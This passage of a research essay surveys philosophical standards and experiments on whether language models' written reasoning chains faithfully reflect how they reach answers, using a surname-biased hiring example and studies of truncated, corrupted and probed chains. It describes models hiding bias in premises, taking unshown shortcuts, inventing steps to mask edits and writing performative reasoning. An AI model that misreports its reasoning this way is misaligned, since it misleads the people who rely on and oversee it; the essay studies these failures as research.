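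One explanation of this form is "The model believed that the applicant had three years of relevant experience, and wanted someone with five." How well it predicts the model's behaviour depends on which cases one checks. Suppose the surname changes the recommendation for 3 applicants in every 100. An explanation that leaves out surnames could still give the right prediction for the other 97, and the clinic might be satisfied with that. But it would be wrong for the 3 applicants who have the most reason to ask for an explanation. Zerilli accepts that some situations require deeper explanations, and suspected discrimination is plausibly one of them.

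Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects the approach of both papers. Graff divides theories of reason explanation into two families and argues that neither applies to black-box models or to the methods designed to explain them:

- On *causal or dispositional* views, the system's causal or dispositional states would have to ground the normative attitudes characteristic of motivating reasons, such as taking something to count in favour of a decision. Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could do so.
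- On *interpretative* views, a reason explanation should show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever provides it should therefore be able to answer normative why-questions about the decision-maker accurately. It also requires the assumption that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs.

Graff concludes that causal explanations suit these systems better, and that talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much and rely on the systems too heavily.

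The argument is about explanations of black-box classifiers. Language models may come closer to meeting the interpretative conditions, because they can at least produce an answer to any why-question. If asked why charity clinics don't count, the hiring model might write that a clinic is less demanding to run than a hospital ward. That answer would be inaccurate, because the model would have counted charity clinics for another applicant. Since a listener can also ask why the decision-maker accepted a premise, a requirement to answer why-questions accurately covers the premises too.

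### Access to the mechanism

The causal explanations Graff prefers require some knowledge of the system itself. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes three kinds of transparency. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and input data.

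A reasoning chain provides none of these. It comes from one run and leaves out the computation behind line 2. Run transparency would expose the surname's effect on this applicant, while functional transparency would show whether the model generally counts experience differently for different surnames. The main difficulty is that a reader may not be able to use this knowledge. As Zerilli points out, a neural network is formally open to inspection because it consists entirely of operations that someone could compute, but this does not reveal how it reached a particular decision. A complete printout of the activations would contain the surname's effect somewhere, but the applicant would not be able to find it.

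Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that models cannot provide this knowledge in words either. Sarkar calls an explanation *mechanismal* if it represents facts about how the model made its prediction, such as its structure, weights or training data. When asked to explain itself, a model writes an *exoplanation*, a text that looks like an explanation but is not based on such facts. The model produces this text by predicting more tokens, and if it has no access at that point to facts about how it produced its earlier output, the text cannot reflect them.

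Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had fabricated. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and the answer was that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. This answer also fails Choi's more lenient standard, since it did not fit the facts.

The argument about access applies less well to a chain that a model writes before answering. Lines 1 to 3 of the hiring chain help to produce line 4, so they are part of how the model reached its recommendation. The argument is stronger for the premises, since line 2 does not show where "three" came from. Even there, "cannot" is too strong, because a language model of the usual design can draw on activations from earlier positions, as well as on the words, when it writes each new word. Some information about the surname's effect may therefore be available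 to the model, but the model will not necessarily report it.

Sarkar also accepts that users often need help with a decision more than they need an account of the mechanism. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula mostly wants to know what the formula does. The hiring chain is useful in this way because a recruiter who reads "three years" can open the CV, notice the charity clinics and overrule the model without learning about the surname.

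Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants to describe a model's internal states in the terms people use for one another, such as beliefs and goals. Philosophers call these states *propositional attitudes* because each is an attitude to a proposition. Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a model is not enough. For example, a model that represents a demographic group and the denial of loans might believe that lenders often turn the group down, or its goal might be to turn the group down.

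Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, in which a separate system would list a model's most relevant attitudes over time. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move. *Reason logging* would add a link wherever one attitude played a substantial role in forming another. *Mechanism logging* would add the internal mechanisms responsible for each attitude.

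If the hiring model had judged that people with this surname exaggerate their experience, a reason log could show that judgement leading to line 2. But the surname may have affected the count without any such judgement, in which case the reason log would contain nothing about the surname and only the mechanism log could reveal its effect. Chalmers makes a similar point about sycophancy, which a model can display without having the concept of it.

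Chalmers considers reasoning chains too often unfaithful and too incomplete to serve as thought logs, even though they are already in sentences. The main objection to his standard is that nobody can yet meet it. Existing methods for reading activations each capture only part of what a log would need, and he expects the work to take decades. Critics may also deny that models have beliefs or goals. He replies that even a thermostat represents one temperature and aims at another, and that states this simple can still help explain what a system does.

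### Consistency and commitment

The clinic could also discover the surname's effect without looking inside the model, by comparing what the model writes about different applicants. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, gives a reason to make such comparisons. He argues that users need *systematicity* to deal with not knowing why they should accept a network's output, which he distinguishes from not knowing how the network works. A model's outputs should fit into a body of thought that is consistent, coherent, comprehensive and based on as few principles as possible. An explanation that cites a principle is not enough if the model would cite a different one as soon as the user objected.

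This helps users understand an output, decide whether to accept it and check that it is fair. Queloz notes that we expect judges and hospital ethics committees to show how their decisions follow from general principles that they apply consistently. The hiring chain looks fine by itself because the origin of line 2 is hidden, but comparing it with the chain for the same CV under the other surname shows that the model counts charity work for one person and not for the other.

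But a biased model can also be consistent. Suppose the model stopped counting charity work for all applicants because people with certain surnames had done more of it. It would then apply one simple principle to everyone, and comparing its reasoning chains would not reveal where that principle came from. Queloz acknowledges a similar limit in science, where a systematic theory is not guaranteed to be true. He also thinks that how systematic a model needs to be depends on what people need it for.

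The philosopher Robert Brandom treats giving reasons as a social practice. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he argues that anyone who asserts something takes on a *commitment*, which brings further commitments, and that the speaker may or may not be *entitled* to it. Speakers keep track of each other's commitments and entitlements. Many claims stand by default until someone has grounds to challenge them, and the speaker must then defend or withdraw them. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applies this standard to a short answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The question is whether a model that explains itself is taking part in this practice or only producing text that resembles it.

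Writing line 2 commits the hiring model to the view that running charity clinics is not relevant experience. If the clinic points out that the model counted such work for someone else, the two commitments conflict, and the model is no longer entitled to line 2 unless it can resolve the conflict. Under this standard, where a premise came from matters only once someone has grounds to ask about it, and an applicant who sees only one chain has no such grounds.

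Brandom's account also assumes a speaker whom others can hold to what it has said. People often adjust their later conduct to fit the reasons they have given, as Peters argues, but a model might admit the inconsistency when the clinic points it out and then repeat it with the next applicant. It would then make more sense to hold the clinic to the commitment, since the clinic chose to act on the model's advice.

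### What the listener already believes

In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) argue that whether an explanation is good depends partly on the listener. Their definition starts from *counterfactual* explanations, which cite something that would have changed the outcome had it been different, and also considers the listener's prior belief in each fact the explanation could offer. They argue that language models' outputs are difficult to explain well by this standard.

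Both the surname and the count of three years pass the counterfactual part of the test, so the choice between them depends on the listener. A recruiter who assumes that names don't affect the model's output would learn most from hearing about the surname. A developer who already knows that they do would learn more from hearing that the model ignored the charity clinics. The recruiter learns too little from the hiring chain, but the developer may find a useful clue in it.

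A definition of explanation that depends on the listener is hard to apply to a reasoning chain, because many people may read the same chain and the model usually has no information about what they believe. It also makes it hard to certify a chain as a good explanation in general. A listener who wrongly trusts the model is unlikely to ask for the fact that would correct this, so someone else has to discover that fact.

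### Where the verdicts differ

| Standard | Demand on the inference | Demand on the premises' origin | Verdict on the hiring chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barez and colleagues | Steps are sound and affect the answer | Disclose every critical cause | Fails completeness |
| Zaman and Srivastava | Text matches the computation it describes | No general duty to mention a cue | Incomplete, but not for that reason unfaithful |
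| Baum and colleagues | Cite information the system relied on | Include a cue if it was significant | Fails |
| Zerilli | Describe beliefs and aims, and track behaviour | Often none | May pass, unless discrimination calls for more |
| Graff | Cite genuine motivating reasons | Answer why-questions accurately | Fails |
| Creel | Know the algorithm, its code or the run | Know how the system processed the input | Provides none of the three kinds |
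| Chalmers | Log attitudes and the links between them | Log the mechanisms behind them, where possible | Too incomplete to serve as a log |
| Sarkar | Ground the explanation in the mechanism | The same | Fails as an explanation, but helps a recruiter check |
| Queloz | Fit the output into a consistent system | Apply the same principles to everyone | Passes alone, fails beside the other chain |
| Brandom | Stand by what one asserts | Defend a premise if challenged | Stands until someone finds the conflict |
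| Mahon and colleagues | Cite facts that made a difference | Consider what the listener already believes | Depends on the listener |

Some of these verdicts change if line 2 happens to be correct. Suppose the job description says that only hospital experience counts. The surname still led the model to leave out the charity years, but leaving them out is now correct, and the model's mistake was to count them for people with the other surname. Zerilli's standard becomes easier to meet, because the chain gives a good justification for the rejection. The recruiter who checks the CV will agree with the model. The chain is as incomplete as before by the standard of Barez and colleagues. The comparison that Queloz recommends still reveals the same inconsistency, although the clinic should now correct it by rejecting the other applicant too.

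The applicant may complain that she had enough experience, but line 2 and the job description are enough to show her that she did not. She might also complain that the clinic would have interviewed her under another name. She would be right, but to show it, someone would have to give the model her CV again with the name changed.

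## Chains whose steps can be checked from outside

A reader of the apple chain can check that the densities support "no", but the text doesn't show whether the model used them. One way to be sure is to have an ordinary computer program carry out the last step instead of the model.

### Letting a program compute the answer

A model that writes an ordinary chain can still answer directly from the question, without using the chain. *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models* (Lyu, 2024) gives an example in which John has 13 Lego sets, sells sets at $15 each, buys eight video games at $20 each and has $5 left. The chain calculates that he earned $195 and spent $160, adds 5 to 195, and ends with the answer that he has 0 sets left. The correct answer is two, because he needed $165 and so sold 11 sets. No step produces the 0, although it would follow from the chain's unstated assumption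 that John sold every set.

Faithful Chain-of-Thought, the method that Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2023, closes this route. The model translates the question into a program with comments in English, and a *deterministic solver*, which always gives the same output for the same program, runs it. For the apple question, the program might be:

```python
apple_density = 0.8   # g/cm³
water_density = 1.0   # g/cm³
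if apple_density > water_density:
    answer = "yes"    # it sinks
else:
    answer = "no"
```

The solver receives the program and nothing else. If f(c) is the output of program c, then p(a | x, c) is 1 when f(c) = a and 0 otherwise. The formula for the overall probability of an answer becomes

p(a | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over the programs c for which f(c) = a

The only uncertainty about the answer is now which program the model writes. We know without an experiment that changing 0.8 to 1.2 is certain to change the answer to "yes". A user's remark that apples float can no longer directly bias the answer towards "no".

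The remark can still change p(c | x) by making the model more likely to write a density below 1. The model could even write a program whose only line is `answer = "no"`, and the answer would still come from that program. The solver adds no knowledge about fruit, so for questions like the one about the pear, the model first states the densities in English and then copies them into the program.

The guarantee also covers only the code. The solver ignores the comments, so a comment crediting the 0.8 to a textbook could be made up. When Lyu and colleagues removed the comments from the worked examples in their prompts, accuracy hardly changed on three of four datasets but fell clearly on the fourth, which is about family relationships.

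Lyu reports that writing programs raised the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, from 63.3% to 72.3% on the GSM8K maths problems. When the model had to work out the answer itself instead of passing the program to a solver, accuracy fell by 50.8 points, so it was far better at writing programs than at predicting their output. On StrategyQA, the general-knowledge set that includes the pear question, programs lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 63.0%, perhaps because such questions are harder to put into code.

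*Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar system and calls its reasoning faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Strictly, the answer comes from the program even when the formulation is wrong, but then the program doesn't represent the question. A program that compared the apple's weight with that of a litre of water would run without error and return "no". Catching such mistakes takes someone who understands both the question and the code. *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems in Chinese, used two models to translate each problem independently and added audits and expert review. The paper still warns that both models may have misread a problem in the same way.

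### Right answers from faulty steps

If no solver runs the steps, a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps support it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also contains the paired-question experiment, looked for faulty steps in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for university students. They used 215 problems whose answers were not easy to guess and kept only the solutions with correct final answers. A language model picked out the steps each answer depended on, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step. The researchers then read the flagged solutions themselves.

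One problem asks for every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. For n = 1, a = 3, b = 2 and c = 3 is a solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning off, found that n = 1 works. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which gives 14, not a multiple of 4. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n from 2 upwards. Its answer is right, but that failed attempt was the only work it showed for n from 2 upwards.

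The missing argument starts by supposing there is a solution with n at least 3. Since 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ − 2aⁿ is even, b is even, and bⁿ is divisible by 8. Then 2aⁿ = 4cⁿ − 3bⁿ is divisible by 4, so a is even. Both 2aⁿ and 3bⁿ are now divisible by 8, so 4cⁿ is as well, and c must be even. Halving a, b and c gives a smaller solution to which the same reasoning applies, but positive whole numbers cannot keep getting smaller forever. For n = 2, a similar argument works with divisibility by 3.

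The researchers compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one from each of three developers. The reasoning model took fewer such shortcuts in all three pairs, and the overall gap was about 17 percentage points. Shortcuts seem more likely on some problems than on others. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems where they had confirmed a shortcut, 65% contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. Shortcuts also appeared in solutions to the 2024 competition, which took place after the models' training data ended, so the models had not simply memorised those answers.

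In a fresh conversation, the strongest models judged their own faulty steps to be clearly illogical. Arcuschin and colleagues take this to suggest that the models were aware of the errors. That may not follow, because it is easier to recognise a bad step when asked about it than to notice it while writing. The researchers also identified the important steps from the logic of the written solution, without testing what caused the answer, so how the model settled on n = 1 remains unknown.

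These models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones are far better at mathematics, but the researchers expect shortcuts to persist as long as training rewards only the final answer. They recommend using chains more to discount unreliable answers than to certify good ones, because a visible flaw is a strong reason to distrust a solution, but a reader who finds no flaw may have missed one.

### Proofs that a computer checks

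A proof checker would have rejected the jump from one failed attempt to a conclusion about every n from 2 upwards. The most popular checker among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its creator, de Moura, writes in *Lean* (2026) that it has a small trusted core, called the *kernel*, and that people can export proofs and check them independently. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says that Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", which arises because no mathematician can personally verify every result.

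Language models now write many of these proofs. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), a system called AxiomProver translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community certified the proof the next day. Its checks correspond to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier:

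- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

None of these questions is about how anyone found the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof would be equally correct if the idea had come from a dream. If t is the theorem, v the fact that the proof has passed the checks, and o any account of its origin, then

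P(t | v and o) = P(t | v)

This is again the condition for leaving out evidence, and it holds almost exactly here. The possible exception is a model whose training rewarded whatever the checker accepts, because it might learn to exploit a bug in the checker instead of finding proofs. Asking Buzzard's fourth question guards against this.

The certificate shows that the hypothesis follows from the axioms, but it doesn't show a reader how, because nobody can follow 17 million lines. Torres notes that the checks do not explain the proof. Transparency of inference requires steps that a reader can follow, so this proof lacks it, even though the inference is about as secure as one can be. At about the same time, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which was written without Lean. People could read that draft, and within hours readers using AI models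 reported problems in it.

A developer can supply a certificate and a readable account together. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, OpenAI published the solutions in August 2026, each with a Lean certificate and a walkthrough of the model's reasoning. The certificate verifies the proof but not the walkthrough, which could misreport how the model found the proof. A proof checker also cannot detect uncredited arguments. Vidmar (2026) reports in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* that two mathematicians recognised their own uncited arguments in the proofs.

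Few subjects other than mathematics allow this kind of checking. In mathematics, the premises are axioms and definitions that anyone can inspect, and the conclusions follow deductively, so no new fact can undo them. Given a rule about floating, Lean could verify that an object of density 0.8 floats in a liquid of density 1, but not that apples have a density of 0.8. In the hiring example, the hard part is deciding what counts as relevant experience. A formal version of the chain would begin after someone had made that decision, so the computer would only check that three is less than five.

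Translating a question into formal language is a further obstacle. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that small translation errors can severely affect the result and that lost information can make a problem unsolvable. It also notes that the search for a solution can grow exponentially with the problem's complexity.

### Asking the model what it accepts

A model can do some of the checking when no formal checker is available. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) presents a system for answering science questions. The system turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "A suit of armor conducts electricity", and uses a language model to generate premises that might entail it, such as "A suit of armor is made of metal" and "Metals conduct electricity". It then uses the same model to assess whether each premise is true and whether the statement follows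 from the premises.

Each reply gives a score between 0 and 1, and the score of a proof is the product of these scores. With invented numbers, suppose the model gives the statement about armour a score of 0.60 when asked about it directly, but gives the two premises 0.95 and 0.98 and the inference 0.97. The proof then scores

0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.90

Since 0.90 is higher than 0.60, Entailer keeps the proof. It then tries to prove each premise the same way, and stops when further steps no longer raise the score or the proof reaches a maximum depth. After doing this for every possible answer, it selects the one with the best proof.

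Entailer writes premises to support a candidate answer, which resembles rationalisation. Given the statement that a rabbit has six legs, an early version argued that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs. However, Entailer also builds proofs for the rival answers and uses their scores to choose between them, so the premises help to determine the answer. This is not guaranteed in a variant that also considers the direct scores. On one set of questions, the answer that variant chose lacked the best proof 16.8% of the time.

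Tafjord and colleagues call Entailer's chains "faithful" because the answer follows from the reasoning, and "truthful" because the chain reflects the system's own beliefs. They count the model as believing a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. Both meanings are unusual. A "truthful" chain can still be false, as when Entailer relied on the premise that plants are forced to grow closer together as water becomes scarce. Nor does calling a chain "faithful" mean that it shows how the network computed the scores.

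Entailer was about as accurate with proofs as without them, at roughly 75% on two sets of questions. Six people at the researchers' own institute compared its proofs for 100 correct answers with explanations from another system, Macaw. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's, and that about 90% of Entailer's premises were correct. On 51 of 500 questions from one set, the proofs led to a wrong answer where the model's direct answer was right. Tafjord and colleagues attributed 47% of these errors to faulty reasoning, 33% to false beliefs, and the rest to the questions themselves. The most common reasoning error was a premise that nearly repeated the conclusion.

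An Entailer chain reveals somewhat more about where its premises came from than an ordinary chain does. A reader knows that the system wrote a premise to support a particular answer and kept it because the model accepted it when queried about it separately. The reader still doesn't know why the model accepted it. The second query is also a weak safeguard if the model tends to answer "yes", because the same tendency could lead it to produce a false premise and then approve it. Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model may sometimes accept contradictory statements, which makes it unclear what it believes.

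### Tying premises to a text

Another approach is to supply all the facts a model needs, so that it need not rely on its memory. Tafjord and colleagues list several earlier systems designed this way, including ProofWriter and Selection-Inference. If such a system uses only those facts, a reader can trace each premise to the supplied list. This works for puzzles with a fixed set of facts, but most people ask questions because they lack the facts.

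A system can instead fetch its premises from documents. *BONSAI* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2025) breaks a claim into smaller claims and judges each against a source, which may be a text, photograph or video. Models first write short observations about the source, each linked to a specific part of it. For each smaller claim, a search program picks the most relevant observations, usually three to ten. GPT-4o starts from a rough probability that the claim is true, adjusts it for each observation in turn, and writes an explanation.

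If the apple chain cited a table of food densities for its 0.8, that would answer the most practical part of the question about where the figure came from. It would not explain why GPT-4o splits the claim as it does, which determines whether the question is about density at all, or why the search program selects some observations as relevant and not others. The observations are a model's summaries, so a reader has to check whether the source supports them. A model that would have given 0.8 anyway can also search for a page that agrees and cite it, and the citation will look the same as if the model had got the figure from that page.

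Citations also don't show what a system left out. When BONSAI gives every possible answer a low score, it can search the source again, using the claims themselves as a guide. This is a sensible way to find details that a general summary missed, but a reader who sees only the last set of observations would also need to know how many rounds of searching came before it.

### Giving one model's chain to another

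Researchers can also check a chain from outside by giving it to other models. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, put one model's chain where another model would normally write its own and recorded the second model's answer. They used five fairly small reasoning models and 100 problems that require calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes. To keep the models from simply copying the answer, they had another model delete any explicit statement of it from the chains.

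Agreement among the models rose from a baseline of 25% to 66% when they shared a chain. The researchers had assembled some of these chains sentence by sentence from several models. The chains therefore contained information that other models could use. In a calculation, though, the last line of working may nearly give the answer, even after someone has deleted the answer itself.

The models also agreed on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the problems right with an empty chain, but only 24% with chains from the smallest of the five models. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 10% to 34% with chains from the much larger QwQ-32B. After Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on these problems, its chains led other models to agree 39% of the time, up from 11%, but those models' accuracy stayed at about 30%.

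People seem to favour chains that score high on agreement between models. In one survey, 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare rated how clear and easy to follow the chains were, and their ratings tracked agreement between models more closely than they tracked accuracy. This is slight evidence, because the survey compared only four ways of producing chains, but it suggests that the agreement test measures something close to plausibility.

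A chain that leads other models to the same answer contains enough to reach that answer, but the first model may have reached it another way. Pal and colleagues note that models with similar training may also share a bias. Such models may then agree for a reason the chain doesn't mention. The test is even weaker at showing where the premises came from, because the second model starts from the premises it is given. Almost any model given the first three lines of the hiring chain would recommend rejecting the applicant, whatever her surname.

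## Testing whether the answer depends on the written chain

A second model can make good use of a chain that the first model ignored. To test whether the first model used the chain, researchers change it and check whether the first model still gives the same answer.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues described four tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They used an assistant model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and sampled 100 chains for each question. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

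In the first test, they cut each chain after every sentence in turn, and also before the first, and had the model answer from what remained. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence out of four, the other three probably made no difference. Let r(t) be the proportion of cases in which the first fraction t of the chain leads to the same answer as the whole chain. The score is the area above the curve of r:

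score = 1 − ∫ r(t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

A score of 0 means that cutting the chain never changed the answer. In a hypothetical example, a model gives its final answer 40% of the time with no chain, 50%, 70% and 90% after one, two and three sentences, and 100% after all four. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.70 under the curve, so the score is 0.30.

In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the tested model then wrote the rest of the chain and answered. In one question, 30% of Huhulians own a television and 24% of those own at least four. In its original chain, the tested model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The scoring works as before, except that r is now the proportion of answers that stay the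 same after a mistake at each point.

| Questions | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (grade-school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

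The chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and ARC Easy. A chain can also affect answers without improving them much. On LogiQA, chains changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so they must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

Lanham and colleagues used the other two tests to look for benefits that a reader of the chain would miss. In one, they replaced chains with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain for each question. Accuracy did not rise, so the extra computing time from a chain could not explain its benefit. In the other, they reworded the beginning of each chain and let the model write the rest. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the model was not relying on information hidden in the original wording.

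Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions a 2024 New York University paper in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of reasoning. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist explains that this takes special training and that the dots still help less than a real chain, because they cannot carry a result from one step to the next.

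### Two causal pictures

nostalgebraist argues that such tests check a simple causal picture:

question → chain → answer

If this picture were complete, the chain would contain everything that the model takes from the question, and p(a | x, c) would equal p(a | c). (Experiments that plant hints in the prompt test the same picture by changing the question instead of the chain.) But the model might also work out the answer in its activations, and this hidden reasoning might then produce both the chain and the answer:

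chain ← hidden reasoning → answer

In the second picture, a chain can be accurate even though the answer does not depend on it. Suppose a model compares the densities of apples and water internally while it reads the question, reaches the answer "no", and then writes the comparison down. The written comparison would correctly describe how the model reached its answer, even though editing it would not change that answer. nostalgebraist expects this on questions that are easy enough for the model to answer without a chain.

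An answer can also depend on a chain that misrepresents the reasoning. Suppose a model writes that an apple's density is "about 0.8" if the user has said that apples float, and "roughly 0.8" if the user has said nothing. It then answers "no" if the chain contains "about". Deleting the line would change the answer, so the chain would pass the cutting test, but a reader would be wrong to think that the density determined the answer. Replacing "about" with "roughly" could expose this code, but rewording would not expose a model whose answer depends on a word that any paraphrase would keep.

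Transparency of inference requires the model to have drawn its answer from the premises. In the second picture the model may have done so, because it used the two densities but not the sentences that state them. Editing the text can't reveal this. Dependence on the written words is therefore useful evidence about a chain, but it shouldn't be required of every chain.

### The language of Paris

nostalgebraist illustrates a further difficulty with corrupted chains through a thought experiment. An experimenter asks you which language people most commonly speak in Paris, then switches on a machine that takes over your voice. You hear yourself say that Paris is in France, that everyone in France speaks Italian, and that the most common language in Paris is… The machine then stops, and you have to supply the last word. You can say "Italian", which fits what you just heard yourself say but which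 you know is false, or "French", which is true but contradicts it. If you say "French", the experimenter records that your explanations are unfaithful.

In the mistake test on easy questions, the inserted mistake is one the model would not have written itself and may recognise as a mistake. If the model does not follow it, that shows how the model treats bad premises inserted by someone else, which is poor evidence about the chains it writes on its own.

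The objection is weaker against tests that cut the chain short. If the machine had stopped after "Paris is in", you would have answered "French" without contradicting anything, and the experimenter could fairly conclude that you didn't need the rest. The objection also matters less on hard questions. No one knows from memory how many Huhulians own four televisions, so a model that gets the right figure despite a corrupted calculation must have redone the calculation somewhere.

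Lanham and colleagues found that larger models scored lower on most tasks. They suggest that larger models can answer more questions without a chain, and nostalgebraist agrees. Chains for easier versions of addition problems also scored lower, which supports this explanation. A low score is therefore partly a sign that the question was easy for the model, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model explains itself worse. Many more questions are easy for today's models than for a model from 2023.

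### Making the model unlearn a step

In 2025 Martin Tutek and others proposed a test that changes the model rather than the text. They take one step from the model's written chain, such as "the density of an apple is about 0.8 g/cm³", and briefly train the model to make that step improbable while preserving its other behaviour. Then they ask the altered model the same question. If its answer changes, they conclude that the model had relied on the content of the step. They score separately whether the answer changes and how far its probability shifts.

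Unlearning avoids the Paris problem because the tester doesn't insert a false statement into the chain. It can also detect reliance in the second causal picture, where the model uses what it knows about densities without using the sentence it wrote. But it is hard to remove only one fact from a network. Training against the density of apples might also damage what the model knows about pears, or about floating in general, so a tester has to check that answers to other questions stay the same. The method also suits recalled facts better than calculated ones, because the sum of two numbers from the prompt may not be stored anywhere for the model to unlearn.

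### When the test changes the result

A model that detects an edit may reason differently because of it. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, by having it add three-digit numbers. To find 111 + 435, the model adds 400, then 30, then 5, and writes each subtotal. The researchers put 256 such chains into a standard format and changed a digit at one step. If the line "511 + 30 =" becomes "611 + 30 =", a model that relies on the line should write 641 instead of 541.

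Across the five steps tested, the model followed the changed number 39.3% of the time on average. Near the end, where it only had to copy the total into its closing line, it copied the changed total about half the time. Otherwise it gave the original total, which it must have gotten from somewhere else, perhaps from earlier lines or its own internal addition.

Kang and colleagues then let the model continue freely after an edit, and sorted 60 of the continuations by hand. The model pointed out the error and corrected it in 44, carried it through to a wrong answer in two, and reasoned with it but still gave the correct answer in eight. In the other six, it invented a step to compensate for the error. For example, after an edit had introduced 500 into the sum 252 + 175, the model wrote "252 + 500 − 325", where the invented subtraction brings the total back to the correct 427.

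The corrections are hard to interpret. A model that corrects a line has clearly read it, yet under the mistake test, its unchanged answer would count as a sign that the chain didn't matter. The model may have corrected the line because it rechecked the sum, or because the line conflicted with an answer it already had, in which case the correction is a rationalisation.

To see what the edit did inside the model, the researchers examined *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much information the network takes from each earlier token. They recorded the attention patterns from 20 problems with no edits and forced the model to use them on edited ones. At the step where it adds the tens, the model followed the changed number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to adjust. With patterns recorded from edited problems, the rate was only 14.7%, so freezing the attention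 was not enough to cause the increase.

The model apparently attends less to a number that looks wrong. If so, editing the text understates how much an unedited chain matters. Forcing the attention could also distort the result, by giving the changed number more influence than a number in that position normally has. These figures come from one step, and Kang and colleagues found similar patterns, mostly weaker, at only a few others. So neither 21.1% nor 73.3% is a safe estimate of how often the model relies on the step in ordinary use.

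### Reading the answer before the chain is finished

Without editing the text, researchers can look for the answer in the model's activations while it is still writing. They usually train a *probe*, a small statistical predictor that estimates the model's final answer from these activations.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from unfinished chains. They applied a probe to the model's activations, made the model answer immediately, and asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answer, if any, the chain so far pointed to. They call a chain *performative* when the first two methods can predict the answer well before Gemini can, because the activations then contain an answer that is not yet evident from the text.

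The gap depended on the type of question. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests general knowledge, the probe and the interrupted model did well from the beginning, while Gemini caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in how the probe's and Gemini's accuracy changed as the chain grew, with 0 meaning that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's text seems to have been for show even on hard questions.

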